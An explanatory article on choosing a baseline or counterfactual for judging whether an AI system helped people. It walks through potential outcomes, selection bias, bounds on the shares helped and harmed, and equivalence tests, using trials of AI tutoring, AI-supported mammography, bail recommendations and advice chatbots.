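# How to choose a baseline for judging whether an AI system helped

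## What it means to say that an AI system helped

To say that an AI system helped someone is to claim that it caused them to do better than they would have done without it. This claim compares two outcomes, but only one of them happened. The other has to be estimated, and most disputes about whether an AI tool works in a clinic, a classroom or a software team are about the basis for that estimate.

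If 100 people bring a problem to an AI assistant and 70 of them solve it, that alone is little evidence that the assistant helped. If 70 would have solved it anyway, the assistant made no net difference. If 40 would have, it added 30 solutions, and if 80 would have, it led to ten fewer. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people if they had not used the AI. The *baseline* is the alternative that an evaluator chooses to compare against, which can be no help, usual practice, a human expert or an older model. In this example the baseline is no AI, so it is the same as the counterfactual.

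### Two outcomes for every person

Statisticians make the idea precise by giving each person two outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome the person would have with the AI, and Y(0) is the outcome they would have without it. The AI's effect on that person is Y(1) - Y(0). If solving the problem counts as 1 and failing as 0, the effect is 1 for someone who succeeds only with the AI, -1 for someone who succeeds only without it, and 0 for everyone else. Jerzy Neyman introduced these *potential outcomes* in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended them to nonrandomized studies in the 1970s.

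To say that an AI system helped is to compare what happened with the system to what would have happened under an alternative, and only the first can be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program. The child cannot also spend that year on the standard program, so no one can observe the new program's effect on that child. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to another cause, so a claim that an AI system helped is incomplete until it specifies the alternative.

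Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that the person or thing would otherwise have stayed as it was. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure they caused it, but only because lights do not usually come on by themselves. Someone who says "I was stuck, I asked the chatbot, and then I had it" is making the same assumption with less reason, since a person who has been stuck for an hour has also spent that time thinking and might have found the answer without help.

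The second way gives up on the individual and asks about the average:

average treatment effect = E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]

Here E means the average over the population. The second equality makes evaluation possible because each term on the right involves only one of the two outcomes, so different people can supply them. We estimate E[Y(1)] from people who have the AI and E[Y(0)] from people who don't, who are called the *comparison group*. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second solve the problem, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points.

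### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

That estimate is only as good as the likeness between the groups. The comparison group has to do about as well as the AI group would have done without the AI, and when people choose for themselves whether to use it there is no reason to expect this. A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Adding and subtracting the users' average Y(0) gives:

users' average - non-users' average = (average effect on the users) + (users' average Y(0) - non-users' average Y(0))

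The second bracket is *selection bias*, the difference that would exist between the two groups even if nobody had used the AI. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, but the students who use it are the keen ones, 80% of whom pass with or without it, while 50% of the others pass. Comparing the two pass rates would make the chatbot appear to raise the pass rate by 30 percentage points.

*Help or Hype?* (2025), a small physics-class study, shows how easily the raw comparison can be read as causal. Of 49 students, 39 chose to use AI tools and 10 did not. The study reports that, from one problem to the next, users gained an average of 0.43 points and the rest lost an average of 1.8, and it suggests that students who engaged with AI had higher learning gains. That may be an accurate description, but it is very weak evidence about the effect of AI, because the ten who declined may have been hurried or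 less interested, and a couple of bad answers can change the average of such a small group a lot.

Selection can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 students in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers first randomly assigned students to get a chatbot and a homework-feedback tool either earlier or later. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points but made no significant difference on the next exam, which students took without AI. Then everyone got access and chose how much to use it. Each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the following exam. Students with less confidence in their ability also used the chatbot more.

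Someone who saw only the second half of that study would conclude that the chatbot did damage. They could be right, because the two halves cover different weeks and the random assignment tested access to both tools together, not heavy use of one. Chen and his co-workers also adjusted for earlier scores and confidence. But a student who is falling behind in ways that last month's exam did not pick up will both ask for more help and do worse on the next exam, and adjusting for last month's exam does not remove that link. The correlation therefore doesn't fully support their advice against using chatbots as tutors.

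The same pattern appeared in a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 customer service agents, about half of whom were randomly given an AI assistant. Agents with lower customer ratings beforehand tended to use it more, so a comparison of heavy and light users would have been skewed by differences in the agents' prior performance. Comparing agents by random assignment avoided this problem and showed that access cut the time needed to identify a customer's issue by 8.2% and raised ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale.

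### How many people the AI helped, and how many it harmed

Suppose a very large randomized trial, which avoids the selection problem, finds that 70% of people succeed with the AI and 60% without it. The 10-point difference is the share of people who succeeded because of the AI minus the share who failed because of it, so the AI may have helped more than 10% of people.

Everyone belongs to one of four types. Let *a* be the share who succeed either way, *h* the share who succeed only with the AI (helped), *d* the share who succeed only without it (harmed), and *n* the share who fail either way. The trial supplies two equations, and the shares must add up to one:

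- h + a = 0.70
- d + a = 0.60
- a + h + d + n = 1

With four unknowns and three equations, one quantity is free. The other three can be written in terms of *a* as h = 0.70 - a, d = 0.60 - a and n = a - 0.30. No share can be negative, so *a* is at most 0.60 (from the equation for *d*) and at least 0.30 (from the equation for *n*). The AI therefore helped between 10% and 40% of people and harmed between 0% and 30%. The shares in each row below would produce the same trial result.

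| Of 100 people | Succeed either way | Only with the AI (helped) | Only without it (harmed) | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| The two outcomes unrelated | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Most harm | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

In general, with success rates p1 with the AI and p0 without it, the share helped lies between max(0, p1 - p0) and min(p1, 1 - p0), and the share harmed lies between max(0, p0 - p1) and min(p0, 1 - p1). Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that such bounds are the tightest possible even with unlimited data. Adding participants makes the estimates of the 70 and the 60 more precise but doesn't help distinguish between the rows of the table, because we never observe both outcomes for the same participant. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people often miss this point about the probability that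 a treatment benefits someone.

The values at the ends of the ranges are less believable than those in between. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that they occur only in extreme circumstances. The bottom row of the table requires an AI with which everyone who would have failed alone succeeds, but half of those who would have succeeded alone fail, and few real tools can have both effects.

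Knowing more about the people narrows the ranges, as Kallus also shows. Suppose half of the participants are novices, whose success rate rises from 30% without the AI to 60% with it, and half are experts, whose rate falls from 90% to 80%. The overall rates are still 60% and 70%. Applying the formulas to each half and averaging the results gives a share helped between 15% and 35% and a share harmed between 5% and 25%. The share harmed can no longer be zero, because the experts' rate could only fall if some of them failed with the AI but would have succeeded without it. The Alibaba experiment also had a group that did worse with the AI. Ratings rose on average, but they fell among the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, and more of those agents' customers came back with the same issue.

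Another approach is to have each person do the task with and without the AI system. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. From those two percentages alone, the share of answers that went from right to wrong could be anywhere from 0% to 17.4%. The paired answers show that, of 736 decisions, 110 (14.9%) went from wrong to right, 23 (3.1%) went from right to wrong, 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong.

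This does not escape the fundamental problem. As in the light switch example, the first answer stands in for what would have happened otherwise, which here is the answer the physician would finally have given without the AI. But a physician who is asked to look again may also change an answer, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the AI's contribution from reconsideration. The 23 reversals still happened, though, and the average had hidden them.

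A third option is to assume that the AI never turns a success into a failure, which makes *d* zero and the share helped exactly 10%. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) examines what changes when outcomes are partly a matter of luck. The basic bounds stay the same, but the assumption of no harm becomes very demanding. The paper proposes a milder assumption, that the AI lowers nobody's *chance* of success. In the 70-and-60 case, its formulas then cap the share harmed at 20%. To see how that share can be above zero, suppose the AI turns certain failure into certain success for 10% of people and leaves the other 90% with a two-in-three chance either way. If the luck with the AI is independent of the luck without it, two ninths of that 90%, or 20% of everyone, would have succeeded without the AI and failed with it. It is very doubtful that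 the AI "harmed" these people, since it left their chance of success unchanged.

These doubts contribute to a dispute over whether the split should affect decisions. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that a doctor should weigh the probability of benefit and the probability of harm separately. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach dangerously misguided. They argue that unless the world is fully deterministic, it is unclear that a patient has a definite outcome under the treatment not given. They also argue that treating whenever the average effect for similar patients is positive produces the most recoveries. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. They would treat everyone, even though treatment could prevent recovery in up to 21% of patients.

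Watson and Beckers answer part of this objection. They consider a rule that counts one harmed patient as heavily as three helped ones, so it allows treatment only if the share of patients harmed is less than half the average effect. Applying the rule requires only an upper limit on the share harmed. In the 49-and-21 example, that limit would have to be under 14%, but the trial alone gives 21%, so we can't tell whether the rule allows treatment without other data or assumptions. For the 70-and-60 AI, the limit would have to be under 5%, but the share harmed could be as high as 30%.

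Dawid and Senn are right when only the total matters. If a solved problem counts the same whoever solves it, the average effect is enough to decide whether to adopt the AI. But people also claim that AI products "helped most users" or "did no harm", and the average effect can't establish either claim. Kallus notes that a change with an average effect of zero can still leave a sizeable group worse off. The distinction between average and individual effects also matters when designers include a penalty for individual harm in an AI system's objective.

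### Four ways to estimate the baseline

The calculations above treat the 60% as known. Evaluators have four main ways to estimate such a number, and each depends on an assumption they cannot fully check.

In a *randomized trial*, chance decides who gets the AI, so the control group's average can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other group without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists problems that can still bias this comparison: control participants who use AI on the side, effects that spill over from one participant to another, uneven dropout, and a model that its developer updates during the trial. For a product already in use, a company can run a *holdout* by keeping a randomly chosen share of users on the old version. This assumes that other people's use of the new version does not affect those users, and it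 measures the gain over the old version, which may itself contain AI. When a whole school system or country gets the AI at once, an analyst can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of places without the AI that matches the past of the place that got it. The analyst must assume that the match would have lasted without the AI.

The easiest method is *self-report*, which means asking people how much the AI helped and assuming they can judge how they would have done otherwise. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, checked that assumption with a randomized trial of 211 undergraduates that also collected the students' own estimates. Among those who used AI to study, 88% called it helpful, and access did raise scores on an immediate test by 7.2 percentage points. Students with access came close to the measured effect when they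 estimated how much AI had changed their scores, while students without access overestimated how much it would have changed theirs.

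## Choosing what to compare the AI with

An evaluator has to choose a baseline before estimating it. An hour with an AI tutor can raise a student's test score by six points compared with no tutoring, but not at all compared with a human tutor. Both figures can be correct. The first is more useful to a student who can't afford a tutor, and the second to a company that already employs tutors.

The baseline to use is whatever would happen if the decision went against the AI. Six are common:

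| Baseline | Decision it informs | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Whether to offer the AI to people who would otherwise get nothing | Almost any help may beat it, so a gain doesn't show that AI was needed |
| Usual practice | Whether a clinic, school or firm should change what it does now | Usual practice differs between places and changes over time |
| Best non-AI tool | Whether to choose the AI over a textbook, a search engine or a checklist | People may not use the best tool even when they have it |
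| Human expert | Whether the AI can stand in for scarce or expensive people | Many users could never have got the expert |
| Older model | Whether to upgrade | Both versions may help, or neither |
| AI working alone | Whether to keep a person involved | A team can beat the AI and still do no better than the person alone |

These baselines can overlap, since usual practice may already include an older AI model. For advice and counselling, it can be hard to say what people would otherwise have done. A comparison with an older model can show that the AI has improved without showing that anyone benefited. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but the versions did about equally well on cancers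 diagnosed between screenings (44.5% and 45.0%). These results can help a hospital decide whether to upgrade, but they don't show a hospital with no AI whether either version would help its radiologists.

### One trial with two baselines

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring with both no tutoring and human tutoring. The company Handshake AI funded the trial, which ran in summer 2026 with 2,383 participants, most aged 18 to 24. They took tests modelled on the GRE, a standardized exam for graduate school admission.

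Each student answered 27 maths or verbal questions, spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes, and then spent an hour in a randomly assigned condition. In 2,139 sessions, the student chatted by text with one of 13 AI tutors. In 140 sessions, a human tutor taught the student by video call. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or taught the exam for at least five years. In the remaining 190 sessions, the student watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone then took a second, matching test without help, so that the score would measure what they had learned.

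The students who watched the videos improved by 7.8 points out of 100. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have credited the AI tutors with about 14 points, more than half of which students gained with no tutoring at all. Measured against the videos, AI tutoring added 6.15 points (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and a half and two more correct answers. Human tutoring added 7.04 points (3.88 to 10.20). The direct comparison put AI tutoring 0.58 points below human tutoring, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 below to 1.03 above. (The figures don't subtract exactly because the direct comparison also adjusts for the order in which students took the two tests.)

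Students who watched videos spent as much time as those who used the AI tutor, but videos are a weak alternative. A student with a free hour and an exam coming up would probably do practice questions, and each AI session included about 20 of them. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of the tutor from that of practice without a group that only practised. If practice alone accounted for three points of the difference, the tutor would be adding about three.

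The baseline also affects their cost figures. They report that Gemma 4 31B, an inexpensive Google model, cost about half a cent per point gained, while a human tutor at $75 an hour cost $4.81, or 918 times as much. But they divide the cost by the whole improvement between the two tests, including what the control group gained from watching videos. Subtracting the control group's 7.8 points gives a little over one cent per added point for Gemma and about $10.60 for the human tutor. The human tutor still costs roughly 840 times as much, but each added point costs more than twice the published figure for both.

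### How to show that two things are about as good

Northcutt and colleagues call AI and human tutoring "statistically equivalent". This is a stronger claim than saying there was no significant difference between them. A trial of ten students would rarely show a significant difference between any two tutors, because its estimate of the difference would be too imprecise.

An *equivalence test* starts with a margin, the largest difference that the evaluator is willing to ignore. Call it M. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests:

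- Can the data rule out that the AI is worse by M or more?
- Can the data rule out that the AI is better by M or more?

If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the two are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between -M and +M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

StudentBench set its margin at 4.09 points, a quarter of the standard deviation of students' gains. The AI tutors passed because the interval, from -2.18 to 1.03, lies well inside that margin.

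The margin for equivalence is generous. Human tutoring beat the videos by 7.04 points, and an AI tutor could lose more than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. But even at the lower end of the estimated interval, AI tutoring would keep about 70% of the benefit of human tutoring.

The result is also less certain than one might expect from the number of students. Only nine human tutors taught each subject, and students who share a tutor don't provide independent evidence about human tutoring. After allowing for this, the main analysis had just 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the estimate of uncertainty is based on. Leaving out students who took both subjects raised that to 7.44, and the result held. A simpler check, which grouped students by tutor but did not adjust for their first scores, did not establish equivalence in either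 subject.

The results also differed by subject. In maths, the AI tutors were 0.88 points ahead of the human tutors (90% interval -1.80 to 3.56) and passed the test. In verbal reasoning, they were 2.19 points behind (-4.31 to -0.07) and failed it, with the whole interval below zero. The trial gives convincing evidence that AI tutoring beats an hour of unrelated videos, decent evidence that it is close to human tutoring in maths, and weaker evidence that it is close in verbal reasoning.

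Often only one side of the margin matters. If the AI is much cheaper, a school may only need to know that it isn't much worse. The school can check this with a *non-inferiority test*, which the AI passes if the unfavorable end of the confidence interval stays within the margin.

An earlier tutoring trial shows how the two tests can give different results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi's maths platform at five UK schools. Pupils who got the opening question of a unit wrong were randomly given either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The chats were also randomly divided between those a human tutor ran alone and those in which the tutor supervised LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and approved or rewrote each message before the pupil saw it.

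| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils corrected a mistake 27.6 percentage points more often with the supervised AI than with a hint, but only 1.8 points more often than with a human tutor. Hints were part of the platform's normal service, so the larger figure matters to a school that has the platform but no tutors. The trial had no group without help, so it can't show how much the hints themselves achieved. Even without help, pupils who ruled out their previous answer and guessed would have been right a third of the time.

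On the next topic, the supervised AI was 5.5 points ahead of the human tutor, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from -1.4 to 12.4. With a margin of four points, the AI would count as non-inferior, because -1.4 is above -4, but not as equivalent, because it might be 12 points better. The result also doesn't establish that the AI was better, although the LearnLM Team and Eedi put the probability of that at 93.6% and describe the advantage as clear.

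### Testing the "12% reduction" in breast cancers

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials when a new method saves money or labor and they want to be sure that patients don't fare worse. In Swedish breast screening, usual practice is double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

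The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20. It was just under that limit, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

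Some of the announcements overstated the 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, which correctly describes the counts. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the difference as an effect of AI, stating that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, made the same causal claim, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases".

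The confidence interval doesn't support these claims. It runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a moderate harm. If AI support made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about 41% of such trials (p = 0.41). By a rough calculation, chance alone gives the difference between two such counts a standard deviation of about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93), which is larger than the observed difference of 11 cancers. A trial would need about 11 times as many women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* repeats the 12% but correctly calls it nonsignificant.

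MASAI is still good evidence for AI support, because the decision was whether to replace some of the second readings. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a significant difference. Most of that rise came from finding more cancers at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women, up from 5.0). Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. Whether the extra detections help depends on how many of those cancers would have become dangerous. The expert panel notes that most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

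The result applies less directly in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. A clinic there would be adding AI to a single reading, so its baseline is single rather than double reading.

### The person, the AI and the two together

When a person makes the final decision, a study can compare three systems: the person alone, the person with AI, and the AI alone. Comparing the person with and without AI helps decide whether to supply the AI, while comparing the AI alone with the person alone helps decide whether to replace the person. Neither MASAI nor the LearnLM trial tested the AI alone, so neither can show what the people contributed.

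Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, examined all three using a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge chose between releasing an arrested person on a promise to return and requiring cash bail. In about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history.

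The difficulty is that a judge who imposes bail removes the evidence about whether it was needed. If a person would have behaved well after simple release, the bail was needless, but nobody observes that release. Random assignment gets around this for the comparison between the judge with and without the formula. In either group, everyone who would have behaved well falls into one of two categories:

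share who would have behaved well = share released who behaved well + share given needless bail

Random assignment makes the share of people who would behave well if released the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. Some of these people are released, and the researchers can observe that they behaved well. The rest are needlessly given bail. Suppose the people who are released and behave well make up 60% of cases without the formula and 57% with it. Needless bail must then have risen by three percentage points, even though no one can identify which cases were needless.

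The formula alone is harder to assess because it never made the decisions. But its recommendation is known for every case, and where it agreed with the judge, the two would have been right or wrong together, so only the disagreements matter to the comparison. In 195 of the 943 cases in which the judge worked alone, the formula recommended bail and the judge released the person, so the researchers could see what followed. In another 89, the formula recommended release and the judge imposed bail, so the outcome under release is unknown. Assuming the best and then the worst about these unknown outcomes gives upper and lower bounds on the difference between the formula and the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues tighten these bounds by also using the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

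Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly improve the decisions. The formula alone would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. Even if all 89 people in the unknown cases would have behaved well, they are too few to offset the people the judge safely released against the formula's advice. The same method can assess an AI that was not in the trial, as long as that AI can be run on the old cases. The researchers gave the case details to the language model Llama 3, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

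The preferred system also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new violent crime, the data favor the judge over the formula if a needless bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a mistaken release. For failing to appear in court, a needless bail has to count at least 1.63 times as much. Below these weights the comparison is inconclusive, and the data don't favor the formula at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present these results as an illustration of the method. They also judge each decision by what the person would have done if released, without considering whether bail would have prevented it.

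### What practitioners advise

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes what people can do. Choosing a control condition was among their main difficulties. Some studies give the control group only internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or different software. Two studies of the same model can report different effects just because one control group had better help.

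One interviewee gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, and some of that technology once counted as AI. A study of Copilot measures what it adds to the features already in the control group's editor. The interviewees recommended describing the tool or workflow that the AI displaces, and using standard sets of control tools in common settings such as academic research. They also wanted the choice of baseline to match the decision that the results will inform. The group was small, mostly based in the United States, and included only one person from an AI company, but the trials above support its advice.

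Terms differ between papers. Paskov and colleagues call the alternative within a study the "control condition" and reserve "baseline" for the reference point that connects results across studies or over time.

### A procedure for choosing and stating the baseline

Take a school that cannot afford tutors and is considering an AI tutor for students preparing for the GRE.

1. Write down what will happen if the school decides against the AI. If it would hand out a workbook of practice questions, the workbook is the baseline.
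2. Describe that alternative in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including how long students would spend on it, who would help them and whether any of their tools already contain AI.
3. Check what the comparison group in the available evidence actually received. StudentBench's control group watched unrelated videos, so its 6.15 points probably overstate the gain over a workbook.
4. To claim that the AI is as good as the alternative, choose the margin before seeing the results. Compare it with the alternative's whole benefit, so that an AI that loses most of that benefit cannot pass.
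5. If a teacher will supervise the AI, decide whether the school also needs to know how the teacher or the AI would do alone.
6. Put the alternative, the outcome and the interval in the same sentence as the result. The school could write: "An hour of AI tutoring raised scores on an immediate GRE-style test by 4 to 8 points more than an hour of unrelated videos did, and we don't know how it compares with our workbook."

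## Choosing the comparison for advice and counselling

People who don't ask a chatbot about a headache or a failing relationship usually ask a friend, use a search engine, see a professional or wait for the problem to pass. The choice varies from one person to the next, so a trial that compares the chatbot with no help at all may use a baseline that applies to hardly anyone.

The outcome is also hard to choose. Someone can follow advice and be no better off, and almost any conversation can lift a person's mood for a while. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which people talked with an AI that either sought a personal relationship with them or avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI lifted their mood by 2.5 percentage points more in the moment, so an evaluator who only asked people how they felt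 after each chat would have recorded a benefit. But this advantage shrank over repeated conversations, and their psychosocial health did not improve.

### Advice on personal problems

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed to separate the effect of advice from the effect of conversation. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

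In eight of the nine conditions, participants discussed their chosen problem. These conditions combined three settings: whether the instructions to the model stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether the model saw the participant's personal information. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked with the same model about a hobby or interest. Everyone filled in well-being questionnaires before and straight after the conversation, and about 95% returned to fill them in again two to three weeks later.

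| Outcome | Personal advice compared with hobbies | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported following the advice | 16 percentage points higher (75.6% and 59.5%) | 10 to 22 points higher |
| Well-being straight after | 0.09 lower | 0.15 to 0.03 lower |
| Well-being 2–3 weeks later | 0.02 lower | 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher |

Most of the hobby group also reported acting on something the chatbot had suggested, so the 75.6% on its own could overstate how much chatbots influence people's decisions. The chatbot gave less advice in the hobby conversations, so part of the 16-point gap may exist because that group had less advice to follow.

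The well-being score combines ten questionnaires. Luettgau and colleagues report that both kinds of conversation temporarily raised well-being, but talking about hobbies raised it more. When they write in the abstract that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", they are comparing people who received it to the hobby group, not to how they felt beforehand. By the follow-up, the difference had almost gone. If the score is scaled in the usual way, with a standard deviation of about one, the interval rules out a lasting advantage for personal advice of more than about 4% of a standard deviation over talking about hobbies.

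The hobby group also shows why a difference between people who followed advice and people who didn't is not good evidence that the advice worked. Among people who got personal advice, those who followed it had gained 0.11 more in well-being by the follow-up than those who didn't, but in the hobby group the same gap was 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Followers also rated the advice about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better, and that gap was the same in both groups. A company that surveyed only its own users would have found them satisfied, and developers also use such approval to train their models.

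Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice. But compared with the hobby group, personalized advice made no lasting difference (the interval ran from 0.06 lower to 0.06 higher).

Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition became noticeably more depressed or anxious by the follow-up. The rates were similar after personal advice and after talk about hobbies, so they are not evidence that the advice caused this.

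The researchers later enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and added two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026) reports that between 74.6% and 79.3% of those who discussed personal problems followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. There was still no lasting gain in well-being.

This is good evidence that one session of AI advice does no more for the average person's well-being than one session of AI small talk. The trial did not compare either one with talking to a friend or with having no conversation. Well-being in both groups returned to about where it had started, which suggests that neither conversation did much lasting good, but that is only a before-and-after comparison. The trial also provides little evidence about people in crisis or people who consult a chatbot every day.

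### Medical advice to the public

For medical symptoms, the natural comparison is with whatever people would otherwise have consulted. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford used this baseline in a trial published in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their own choice, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Given scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reports that the control group could use an internet search, the National Health Service website or their own experience.

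The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Alone, the models identified the condition with 95% accuracy, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases. People using the models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in less than 44.2%. Those who used a search engine instead identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant advantage. The control group did no worse than the chatbot users at choosing the next step.

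The fall from 95% to under 35% measures how much worse people did with the models than the models did alone. Judging whether the chatbot helped requires comparing its users with the control group instead. A developer who compared the models' 95% with the searchers' 40% could advertise a gain of 55 percentage points, even though people did worse with the chatbot than with a search engine.

Much of the loss came from how people described their symptoms. In two conversations about the same type of stroke, one participant described the sudden onset of "the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate care. The other described a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Some participants also ignored correct diagnoses.

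The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) quotes the study's lead doctor, Rebecca Payne, warning that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. It can be, but the study didn't show that it leads to more dangerous decisions than searching the web. The reported disadvantage of using a chatbot was in naming the condition, and people can name a condition wrongly and still go to the right place for help.

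The participants were also acting out written scenarios, and the models date from 2024. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that the models' medical knowledge was already so extensive that it would be hard to improve. Today's chatbots could still do better by asking people better questions, so the trial is weak evidence about them.

Newer tests of models alone don't fill this gap. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health tool, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the rigid question format contributed to the failures, and compares that format with messages written as a patient would write them. This is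 a fair challenge to the 52% figure, but neither paper has a comparison group of people without the tool. Some of those people would have stayed at home anyway, so neither paper can show whether the tool makes emergencies more or less dangerous.

### Waiting lists and active controls in therapy trials

Trials of therapy chatbots often compare them with a *waiting list*, whose members get the chatbot only after the trial ends. Others use an *active control*, which gives the comparison group something else to do, such as reading a self-help book or talking to a nurse.

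The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot compared its chatbot with a waiting list. *The Digital Mirror* describes this month-long trial of Therabot, by Heinz and colleagues, in 210 people with conditions including depression and anxiety. The comparison suits a clinic that would otherwise leave people waiting. But it can't show whether Therabot's therapeutic content made the difference, because Therabot users also got attention, a daily routine and a reason to expect improvement, which people on the waiting list didn't.

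The choice of comparison can greatly change how much a chatbot appears to help. Suppose that over a month a depression score falls by 6 points with a therapy chatbot, 5 with a general chatbot and 2 on a waiting list. The therapy chatbot is 4 points better than the waiting list, but only 1 point better than the general chatbot. The other 3 points come from whatever the two chatbots have in common.

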